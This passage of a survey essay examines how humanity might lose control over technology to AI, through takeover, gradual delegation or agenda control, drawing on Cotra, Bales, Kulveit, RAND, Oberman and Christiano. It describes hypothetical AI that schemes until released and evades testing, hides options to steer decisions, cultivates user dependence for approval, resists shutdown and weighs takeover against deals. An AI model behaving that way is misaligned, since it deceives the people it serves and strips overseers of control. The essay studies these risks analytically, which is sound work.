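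People could lose control without any secrecy if events moved too fast. AI Impacts treats this as a separate argument, based on the claim that people need time to make choices that are better than random. If developers released a new generation of a technology every month, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would be 24 generations behind. But AI could also help people deliberate faster, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI system's own projects would also often have to wait for factories and experiments.

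### Why invention matters most

The ability to invent affects the direction of technology more than any of these means of influence, because an inventor determines what the options are, while persuasion and money can help a system get one option chosen over another. In Dosi's account, engineers who share a paradigm already overlook distant alternatives. If AI systems produced most of the workable designs, people would choose among trajectories those systems had looked for and reported.

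Suppose that a government asks an AI system for ways to store electricity through the winter. Ten designs would work, but the system presents only three. Officials can build prototypes of all three and choose freely among them. Their tests would show whether each of those designs works, but would not reveal the other seven. If the system had left those out because they did not suit its aims, it would have steered the technology's direction even though officials made the choice. Lock-in could then make it expensive to switch to one of the seven.

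People can protect themselves against a system that omits designs by asking several systems. If three independently built systems each omit a given design half the time, all three omit it only one time in eight. Three copies of one system would tend to omit the same designs, so asking all of them would reveal little more than asking one.

AI research can produce systems that carry out further AI research. Bengio and colleagues expect that if AI systems became as good as a laboratory's best researchers, the laboratory could speed up its work considerably by running many copies of them. People might then have little time to study one generation of AI before it had designed the next.

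Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, also emphasises invention, but he thinks superintelligent AI would be dangerous even if it never escaped control, because of the power it gives and because it would make destructive technologies easier to create. If he is right, even an obedient system could weaken humanity's collective control by enabling a few people to build what nearly everyone else would forbid.

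### The child who inherits a company

People who employ a more capable agent may be unable to tell whether it is serving them. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* illustrates this with an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must use only interviews and work trials to choose someone to run it. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "schemers", who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

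None of the child's tests can identify the saints. If applicants explain their plans, the child cannot tell which plan is best. If the child hires whoever makes the most childlike decisions, that person will run the company as an eight-year-old would. A trial period favours whoever makes the child happiest or reports the most money, and a schemer can behave perfectly until the trial ends.

Cotra compares this hiring process to the training of AI models. Developers reward a model for behaviour that people approve of, but they know little about how the model works inside. A financial model might learn to put customers' money into fraudulent schemes that appear to earn excellent returns. A model trained to design medicines might come to value knowledge of physics and chemistry for its own sake, because gaining it had usually led to better drugs. If the model then realised that its developers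 would want to correct this goal, it could act as they wished until they released it.

Testing finds some faults much more reliably than others. If a model errs at random in one situation out of 1,000, testers who try 3,000 situations have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a model misbehaves only when people can no longer shut it down, and can tell a test from a real situation, testers may never see a failure however many tests they run.

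The analogy makes people look more helpless than they are. Developers can run a model thousands of times on the same task and partly examine its internal workings, which the child cannot do with an applicant. Cotra reports that optimists also expect AI models to help supervise one another and researchers to practise on weaker systems first. Pessimists reply that once schemers were collectively stronger than people, they would gain more by cooperating than by exposing each other. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses Cotra's analogy to explain why capable systems might be hard to test, but rejects the conclusion that humanity is doomed if such systems arrive soon.

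### The counterexample of ordinary software

AI Impacts raises an objection to its own argument. People already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it does not generally disempower them, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. Navigation software chooses turns, spam filters sort mail, and banks' computers approve card payments faster than a clerk could. Users still decide what the software is for and can replace it if it serves them badly.

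People therefore lose control to systems that make better decisions only if those systems also have aims of their own that conflict with people's, or if people cannot judge the systems' work. Navigation software meets neither condition, because it has no aims of its own about where drivers go, and drivers notice when they arrive late. Cotra's schemers do have aims of their own. Her sycophants want only the child's approval, but they can still ruin the company because the child cannot recognise bad management.

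Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that capable systems will necessarily have far-reaching aims. Grace thinks a system could plan strategy for a supermarket chain while behaving like someone trying to make the chain profitable, with no drive to reshape the world. A system that perfectly pursued a goal, by contrast, would take every opportunity to advance it, and so would have a use for almost any resource. Buyers might prefer the first kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Short-term aims also give a system little reason to seek power. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the time raising money to get better at chess.

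Grace also considered a future in which customers mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, without pursuing goals. This has since become less likely. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI companies were focusing on agents that plan and act autonomously, and argued that commercial and military competition favours greater autonomy. But an agent can work alone for a long time towards a goal that ends with the task, so the move to agents does not show that AI systems will develop lasting ambitions.

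### Decisive decisions and the means to act

Even if AI systems made most decisions, people could keep the important ones. A heating controller may switch a boiler on and off thousands of times in a winter, but it does so to maintain a temperature the owner chose once. Conversely, an AI system that made only one decision a year would have great influence over a country's technology if it decided which line of research the country should fund. Control therefore depends more on which decisions constrain the others, and whether people can reverse them, than on how many decisions people make.

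AI systems also need the means to use their skill. They generally cannot own property or hold office, so they have to work through people and organisations that can. AI Impacts observes that power takes many forms, and that greater competence may not outweigh all the others in time. It is also unclear how far even a well-resourced strategist can plan events that are hard to predict.

But people can easily give an AI system the means it lacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could now lead an organisation entirely remotely, so a system with internet access could take many of the actions a chief executive can. It would lack the legal authority, but a manager could provide that by signing whatever it recommended.

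AI Impacts also compares AI systems to companies, which are more competent than any individual but do not overpower their customers. People could track which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. This would work best if users could judge what they were getting and the competing systems were independent. It would give little protection against systems that colluded or a flaw that every supplier shared.

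### What counts as disempowerment

AI systems could become powerful without making people less powerful. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do more, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Concluding directly from this argument that people will be disempowered confuses the two kinds of power.

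Bales, a philosopher, describes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people:

- Domination: AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. A coach who directs a basketball team with the players' consent and for their benefit has power over them but does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation: People lose the ability to build good lives, for example because AI systems have taken the resources they need.
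- Disenfranchisement: People lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Losing control over the direction of technology is most like disenfranchisement, and it could happen to people who were free and comfortable. Bales imagines humanity flourishing on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. A less remote case would be a rich country whose citizens chose their jobs and governments but had no influence over which technologies AI systems developed.

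The country might even like the results. Grace argues that AI systems trained on human examples could end up with values about as close to ours as other people's are. This would be a good reason to doubt that a future outside human control must be bad, but people would still not control it.

Bales thinks AI systems are most likely to dominate people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, if such a zone exists. A weaker system could not overpower people, while a stronger one might gain little from their labour and have nothing to fear from them. But a system above this zone might still take the resources people need if its ambitions were unbounded, even if people posed no threat and had nothing to offer.

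A system might also prefer trade to force, since people could retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill explained how training AI systems to avoid risk could make deals more attractive to them. Suppose a system can either get 1 unit of resources by agreement or attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of gaining 50 units and a 90% chance of gaining nothing. The attempt would gain 5 units on average, so a system indifferent to risk would make it. But if the system values resources by their square root, it values the attempt at about 0.7 and the agreement at 1, so it accepts the agreement.

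Even this cautious system prefers to attempt a takeover once its chance of success rises above about 14%. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that a deal with a self-preserving AI system would probably last only until the system could take over.

### The premises

Bales lists ten empirical claims that bear on whether AI systems would radically disempower people.

| Subject | Claims |
|---|---|
| Goals | Some AI systems will pursue goals. Some of those goals will be large in scale and reach far into the future. People will lack the control needed to make the goals compatible with human flourishing. The goals will give the systems reason to seek power. |
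| Ability to gain power | Some of these systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks. They will outnumber people. People will voluntarily hand them substantial power. |
| Circumstances | The Goldilocks zone exists. Force will serve AI systems better than peaceful cooperation. They will gain the power to do things in ways that disempower others. |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten claims would give a poor estimate of the risk. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all ten would be about 11%. But Bales says that people could be radically disempowered even if some of the claims were false, and the chances are not independent. For example, people are more likely to hand power to AI systems that are much more capable than humans. He considers the existing arguments speculative and the question unsettled, though he guesses that AI systems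 will not seek power insatiably.

AI systems could take over the direction of technology without outnumbering people or using force. For this to happen, they would have to become much better than people at inventing, and people would have to rely on their designs. The systems would also need aims that conflict with people's, or do work that people could not judge, and people would have to lack an independent source of alternatives. The last condition depends partly on policy, since governments and companies can pay for separate research even when relying on a single AI system would be cheaper.

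## The view that control is lost through delegation

People could lose control over the direction of technology by delegating decisions to AI, even if no AI system sought control. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps, each of which may be sensible, and people lose influence without any seizure of power.

### Why institutions serve people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known version of this argument. It came out in January 2025 and was later presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its lead author, Jan Kulveit, is the critic of determinism who hopes that humanity will become better at acting together.

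The argument starts from why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control, since they can vote and choose what to buy. These systems have also always needed human work and participation, which gives people bargaining power even when nobody plans to consult them.

In the economy, firms need workers and so must pay wages, which people spend on things they want. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose both the income and their part in business decisions. In culture, ideas have so far depended on people to express them and pass them on. AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, and some of it might spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep citizens reasonably content. A government staffed by AI systems and funded by AI companies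 could run efficiently without much participation by citizens.

When people lose control of one system, the others also become harder to correct. Suppose AI displaces most of a country's workers, who then demand a tax on AI companies. The government now gets most of its revenue from those companies and has little to fear from a general strike. AI systems also write most of the news voters read about the proposed tax. The workers can still vote, but they have lost much of their leverage over politicians between elections.

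In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who study one system often expect another to solve the problem. Economists may rely on the state to regulate markets, while political scientists may rely on culture to restrain the state. He accepts that each system can influence the others, but if all of them come to depend less on people at the same time, relying on one to keep people in power only puts more strain on it.

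People now influence the direction of technology through what they buy, where they work and what their governments fund. On this view, all these influences could weaken together. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes humanity's ability to steer in such a future as dissolved rather than seized, as it would be in a takeover.

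Some evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxpayers. Many of them are autocratic. But Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. People may therefore be able to keep some control after losing bargaining power if they secure that control in law beforehand.

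### Who can decide on a committee

Mathematician Alvin Moon and policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, of the American think tank RAND, have tried to make this kind of loss measurable. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

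They describe three mechanisms by which people lose influence:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems join the groups that decide.
- AI agenda control: AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

A hypothetical committee has nine seats and needs six votes to fund a research project. When people hold all the seats, any six of them can approve a project, and there are 84 ways to choose six from nine. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

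| Seats held by AI systems | All-human groups of six | All-AI groups of six | Who can approve a project without the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0 | People |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | People |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | People |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | People, if all six agree |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | AI systems, if all six agree |

If a decision needs the votes of six of the nine seats, humans can decide alone until the fourth seat goes to an AI system, and AI systems can decide alone once they hold six. The loss of human control shows up earlier in the number of all-human coalitions than in the number of human seats. After the first replacement, people still hold eight seats, but two thirds of the six-member coalitions that could decide without an AI system are gone.

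People may lose the power to reverse the process before AI systems can decide anything alone. If the nine-member committee needs six votes to change its membership, six people can still remove an AI system when AI systems hold three seats. Once AI systems hold four seats, the five remaining people can't remove one without an AI system's vote. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. On this committee, a minimum of six human seats would let people both make decisions and remove AI systems without any AI system's vote.

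People can also lose influence even when no AI system has a vote. Suppose the committee automates its paperwork, shrinks from nine people to three and still requires a two-thirds majority. Two people can now make decisions that used to take six. Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also meet that definition, so it measures how concentrated power is. Whether people or AI systems hold that power depends on who belongs to the coalition.

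The count also depends on who controls each vote. If a minister tells an AI system how to vote, its vote is effectively the minister's. If one company supplies six systems that always vote alike, the committee has effectively given two thirds of its votes to one member.

### Choosing the menu

Agenda control is power over an outcome that comes from choosing which options the decision-maker sees. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people never learn about the options an AI system excluded.

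Suppose an official is choosing one of ten research programmes, which she would rank from first to tenth if she saw them all. An AI system shows her only three, and she always picks the one she likes best. If it shows her the eighth, ninth and tenth, she picks the eighth. Whoever chooses which three she sees can get her to pick any programme except her two least favourite, by showing it with two she likes less. She still makes the final choice every time, and nobody tells her anything false. If the three were drawn at random, her pick would rank between second and third on average.

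Lengthening the menu reduces the system's influence only gradually. Whoever selects a menu of *m* options from *n* can obtain any of the chooser's top *n* − *m* + 1. With five of the ten programmes on the menu, the system could still obtain any of the chooser's top six.

The official can protect herself better by thinking of options before she asks. If she has already found her fourth-best programme and can add it to any menu, she will never end up with anything worse. Boudreaux likewise writes down his own ideas before he uses AI, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. The official could also insist on three menus with no overlap before deciding. She would then see nine of the ten programmes and get her second choice at worst.

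The example assumes that the system knows her ranking and has the goal of producing a particular result, but an AI system can narrow people's choices without having any goal. If it learned about research mainly from published papers, it might keep proposing programmes like those that already have many papers. If every ministry used it, they would all overlook the same kinds of programmes.

### An adviser whose influence grows

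Some researchers have proposed "boxing" powerful AI systems, which means letting them answer questions but not act, because people are free to ignore advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this protection can fail over a long relationship. He gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

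In Oberman's model, a person and an adviser interact in rounds. The main variable is reliance, written ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. When ε is 0.2, the person does what the adviser recommends in one round out of five on average, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to this equation:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

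Here η is how strongly a message builds dependence, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 in every round and reliance never fades, reliance rises from zero to 14% after 15 rounds and to 50% after 69. If δ is also 0.01, reliance levels off at 50%.

The adviser in the model is an AI system that has learned to maximise its user's approval. In each round it can either "answer", giving the most helpful reply, or "cultivate", giving a slightly less useful reply that makes the user more dependent. Cultivating lowers approval in the current round but raises it in every later round, because users who rely on the system question it less and rate the same answers more highly. It therefore increases total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough.

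In Oberman's numerical example, each cultivating message costs 0.1 units of approval, and the first one adds 0.01 units to each later round. The adviser gives each round 95% as much weight as the one before. In a 15-round session, the weighted gains over the 14 rounds after the first add up to about 0.097, which is less than the cost. In a 16-round session, they add up to about 0.102, which is more than the cost. The adviser therefore does best by never cultivating in a 15-round session, but by cultivating in a 16-round one.

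The sixteenth round itself leads to very little harm, because the adviser would cultivate reliance only once, raising it to 1%. But if the relationship had no end, the adviser would keep cultivating reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%. If the adviser gave each round 99% as much weight as the one before, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%.

Oberman's main result is that a single check at release cannot limit how much control a person eventually loses. Suppose testers verify that no message changes behaviour by more than the user's current reliance on the system allows. Every message will pass, because a person who follows 1% of the advice can be influenced only 1% of the time. But the system can still increase this reliance by recommending only what the user was going to do anyway. To limit the eventual loss, testers would also have to know how long the relationship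 will last and how much weight the system gives to later approval.

Oberman compares two protections. A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level, which limits how much the adviser can take away in future. His general limit on the loss is informative only for low caps, and with the 95% weighting the cap must be below 5%. A reset ends the relationship before the adviser gains more from cultivation than it gave up, for example by wiping the system's memory every 15 rounds. This removes the incentive to cultivate only if reliance also returns to zero, and a person may well carry their trust over into the next session. Neither protection undoes past decisions, so a farmer who sold his land on an AI system's advice would not get it back. Both also have the drawback of limiting good advice as well as bad.

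The person in the model can only comply with advice or ignore it. A real driver might also use advice as evidence, inferring from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choosing a third route. People who used advice this way might gain control from it. Oberman also assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, and he measures the person's power by what they could secure against the worst possible adviser. He calls his equation for reliance a caricature and has not fitted it to data.

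He leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills through disuse, which could make people dependent even on an adviser with no incentive to encourage dependence. The result for one person and one adviser also doesn't carry over directly to a whole society. Oberman points out that the people in the institution that enforces a cap may themselves be taking advice from AI systems.

### Owners of obedient systems

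In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum summary of the Kulveit paper, one critic argued that if developers learn to make every AI system do what its owner wants, the owners will keep control. Shareholders, directors and ministers could ask their systems how a proposed arrangement would affect their power, and reject any that would end it. Self-interest would be enough to make them do this, so they would not need to cooperate. The critic therefore expected AI to concentrate power among a few people, without a general loss of human control.

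One reply from defenders of the thesis, including its authors, was that powerful individuals have less freedom than they seem to. A chief executive or prime minister gets money and status from an institution, but must serve it in return. Organisations develop and use most AI systems, so a system may faithfully pursue a company's growth even when no individual in the company would have chosen the result. Another reply was that human judgement will be too slow. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to hold a real one will fall behind.

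David Duvenaud, a co-author of the Kulveit paper, offered historical comparisons in an interview with Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These cases show that owning nearly everything at the start does not guarantee control later. They are weaker evidence that AI systems could take the owners' place, because the aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, who wanted it and organised to get it.

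Much of the disagreement was about how far keeping people in charge would set a company back. The commenters imagined two AI companies, one that lets its systems act freely and one that insists on human control. The critic thought the careful company might lose ground only once, while a defender expected it to keep losing ground. If the company loses 20% of its size once and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 80% of the rival's size. If it falls behind by 1% every month, it is down to 30% after ten years and 9% after twenty. Even then it might survive, and the critic asked why only one company could win.

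An owner could also give instructions that lead to a bad outcome. People want incompatible things, such as to be safe and to keep their beliefs unchallenged. An obedient system might respect the second wish and never warn its owner of danger. One commenter called this a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that a system that only satisfies its owner's wishes will not make the owner wiser.

The critic accepted that most people might lose their jobs and their influence, though he thought those who kept control could cheaply support everyone else. He estimated that feeding all of humanity costs only about 1% of the world's output. If he is right, the direction of technology will still depend on some person's wishes, but the wishes of most people affected by it may not matter.

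### Competition for customers

Competition may also reward companies for serving people. A company that sells AI systems needs customers, and if its products leave them worse off, a competitor can offer something better. Customers might pay extra for a product that leaves decisions to them. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* leaves open whether groups that protect human agency would systematically lose to groups that do not.

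For this protection to work, people need money to spend. Most people get theirs from wages, so if AI drives wages down, they will need shares, pensions or public benefits instead. These depend on laws, which a state with little need for its citizens might change. Competition for approval could also favour the product that makes its users most dependent. In Oberman's model, the adviser gets better ratings partly because its users have stopped questioning it.

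### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but not the feedback that would slow it down, and so leave out most of what people would do in response. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards disaster with no serious opposition, whereas people in real societies form movements and fight over new technologies.

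Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe is coming. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to replace them might cause strikes or political upheaval before AI can do so. He calls such a rupture a "social singularity" and says it could change the course of AI in ways that a smooth projection misses. His historical comparisons show that this is possible, but he does not claim they predict what will happen with AI.

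Resistance works best while people still have bargaining power. Hollywood's screenwriters won contractual limits on AI by striking in 2023, when the studios could not make films without them. A strike would achieve much less if the employer no longer needed the workers. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies here too, because people would have to resist early, when they know least about AI's eventual effects.

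*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If institutions do not, remedies that rely on them may fail too. A commenter on the Alignment Forum similarly noted that people were losing influence to bureaucracies and corporations long before AI. This makes it harder to tell how much of any future loss is due to AI, though it does not refute the thesis.

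A different objection is that people can take back what they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not make disempowerment permanent. People may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control must also explain how all of these would stop offering a realistic way to regain it.

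Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might be hard for people to take back decisions they had delegated to AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give up control, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and it would be expensive to remove the systems from every institution that had come to depend on them.

The loss of skills could be hard to notice. If a profession stops recruiting because AI does the work, and 4% of its remaining members retire each year, half of them will be gone after 17 years, even though the law may have allowed people to take the work back throughout that time. In an economic model from MIT, the problem spreads beyond a single profession. People put less effort into learning when AI gives them accurate answers, but the knowledge everyone shares depends on that learning. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI can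 do more harm than good and push shared knowledge past a tipping point.

People can prevent some of this loss of control if they are willing to spend time and money on it. Airline pilots, for example, practise flying by hand in simulators, even though autopilots do most of the flying. People also need the legal power to use such skills. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, an essay on American democracy, sets two conditions for using AI legitimately in public decisions: an identifiable human authority must be responsible for each decision, and the decision must be transparent enough for citizens to contest. Schools must also teach people to use AI without surrendering their own judgement.

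### Measuring the loss

Each act of delegation may look reasonable, so the loss of control would show up mainly in trends. RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and what range of decisions each system handles. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to estimate, before an organisation adopts a new AI model, how it would affect human decision-making.

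Override rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose managers override 10% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2% the next. If the share of bad recommendations also fell from 10% to 2%, the managers may still be catching all of them. If it stayed at 10%, they are missing at least four in five of the bad recommendations. Auditors could distinguish the two cases by planting known bad recommendations and counting how many the managers reject. Airports test security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

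*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, treats deference as harmful only when it leads to effects such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really the user's own.

Auditors also cannot detect agenda control from override rates, since the official with three programmes on her menu may never override anything. They could instead ask independent experts to list options for a sample of decisions and count how many good ones the AI system left out. They could also record who first proposed each project that a funding agency approved. If people's share of those proposals kept falling, the agency would be relying increasingly on options that AI systems had chosen, even if a person signed every grant.

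An organisation could test whether its delegation to AI is reversible by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing which decisions its staff can still make, and how much worse or slower those decisions are. Governments could run similar exercises for essential services. They could also track how much of their revenue comes from taxing people's work. If that share fell steadily, the state would be becoming less dependent on its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

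## The view that people keep control

Some researchers expect people to keep directing technology even if AI systems surpass them at most tasks, but their reasons differ. One is that institutions decide how much power a capable system gets. Another is that people start with nearly all the world's resources and could use their own AI systems to defend those resources. AI might also help people make joint decisions they have never managed to make before. Or a few people might keep control while everyone else loses it. These arguments have different premises, so one could fail while another holds.

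### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trust institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal", they mean that AI is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

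People who hold this view distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely but doubt that it must therefore gain power, because people decide what to connect it to. An AI system might manage a hospital's drugs better than the pharmacists do, but it has no power over the drugs until the hospital lets it place orders and the law lets it sign prescriptions.

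Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant such permissions slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, customers have to change their habits, and organisations may have to restructure. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but they show that a technology can spread widely before people rely on it much.

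Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a system made itself ten times better overnight at inventing medicines, those medicines would still have to wait for clinical trials.

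Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve everything an AI system does, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other machines. Auditors can test a system before release, a circuit breaker can stop it when it passes a safety limit, and designers can limit its access to what its task requires and make its actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

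They think companies will mostly do this for commercial reasons. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. But they admit that the market did not make social media companies careful, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Harm from an AI system that gradually narrowed the options officials considered would also be hard to trace, since there would be no event like a car crash to investigate.

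### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chess is different because computers gain so much there from calculating quickly. Chance plays such a large part in elections that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and they believe trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. Improvements such as better polling could raise that limit, but people could use them too. Researchers have since tested both parts of the prediction.

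People's own interests matter when judging how persuasive an AI is. The earlier study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* tested, among other things, whether language models could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity anyway, so success would not show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

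However, an AI system could influence the direction of technology without asking anybody to act against their interests. An official choosing between two battery programmes usually has nothing to gain personally from either, so the system would only have to change her opinion. Even if the prediction is right, AI systems could still have a lot of influence over such choices.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a broader objection. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that because AI's effects arrive gradually, it must be continuous with earlier technologies, but the essay argues that this does not follow, since the effects may be gradual only at first. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say their case does not depend on slow progress in AI itself, because adoption would take time even if capabilities advanced rapidly. But adoption stays slow only as long as people are willing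 to wait. For example, a hospital losing patients to a more automated competitor might lobby to change the law on prescriptions.

According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would matter because much of the delay in his account comes from having to adapt AI to each new task.

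This kind of institutional control also requires AI systems to reveal their faults in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them. Its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. Ajeya Cotra's schemers, which behave well until they have power, would pass this test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect lies.

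Their argument also covers less than it may seem to. They explicitly leave out military AI and focus mainly on how people use AI, which a country could regulate well without having any say in the direction of the technology.

### If most AI systems work for people

People might keep control even if some AI systems gained power and turned against them, as long as most other AI systems worked for people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out this argument in 2019 and called its main premise the strategy-stealing assumption.

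The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

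In Christiano's version, the players compete for influence over the future. Suppose AI systems serving people manage 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI system manages the other 1%. People could divide their resources into 99 parts, each as large as the hostile system's share, and have every part follow the hostile system's strategy. If all 100 parts have the same prospects, people can expect to end up with 99% of the influence. They might do better, because their 99 parts could cooperate to shut the hostile system down.

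People would not have to know what they ultimately wanted. Their AI systems could acquire money, computing power and allies, which are useful for almost any purpose, and leave the choice of purpose until later. But 99% is only people's expected share. If one of the 100 parts ended up taking everything, people would have a 1% chance of losing all control.

The assumption fails if the rival has strategies that people cannot use to their own advantage. An AI system that needs neither food nor air could threaten to release a deadly virus. People's AI systems could make the same virus, but people would gain little by threatening to release it, because they would be its victims. Some aims are also easier to pursue than others. A system whose only aim was to copy itself could reinvest everything it earned, whereas people want to spend some of their income on living well.

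Christiano thought that if people cared less about the distant future than their rival did, the rival would gain only a one-time advantage. Suppose people have 99 units of resources and the rival has 1. If people devote a tenth of theirs to long-term influence and the rival devotes everything, people can still expect about 91% of the influence (9.9 units against 1). If they devote only a hundredth, they can expect about half. People who later came to care more about the future would already have given up much of their influence over it.

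Manipulation could do more damage, because it can continue year after year. If the rival persuaded people to hand over 5% of their remaining resources each year, people's share would fall from 99% to below half in 14 years. People's AI systems could not simply copy this strategy, because the rival has no gullible owner to persuade. Christiano also worried that people might entrust their resources to a hostile system without much persuasion, because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

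Loyalty could make an AI system less effective. If a system takes only steps that its owner understands, it cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for the owner to follow. Christiano answered that an owner can give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep it under the owner's control. The system would then work out what the owner would want if they thought about it carefully.

A critic asked what would happen if such a system resisted being switched off because it had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would want it to keep running. Christiano expected a system that understood people well to be right about this on average. But even if it were right, people would lose part of their control. The outcome would depend on their considered wishes, as the first condition for control requires, but they might no longer be able to change it.

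The argument therefore requires AI systems that are loyal to people, still accept correction, and are about as capable as any disloyal system. It also requires people either to have such systems manage most of the world's resources before a serious rival appears, or to keep those resources out of the rival's reach.

### Using AI to make joint decisions

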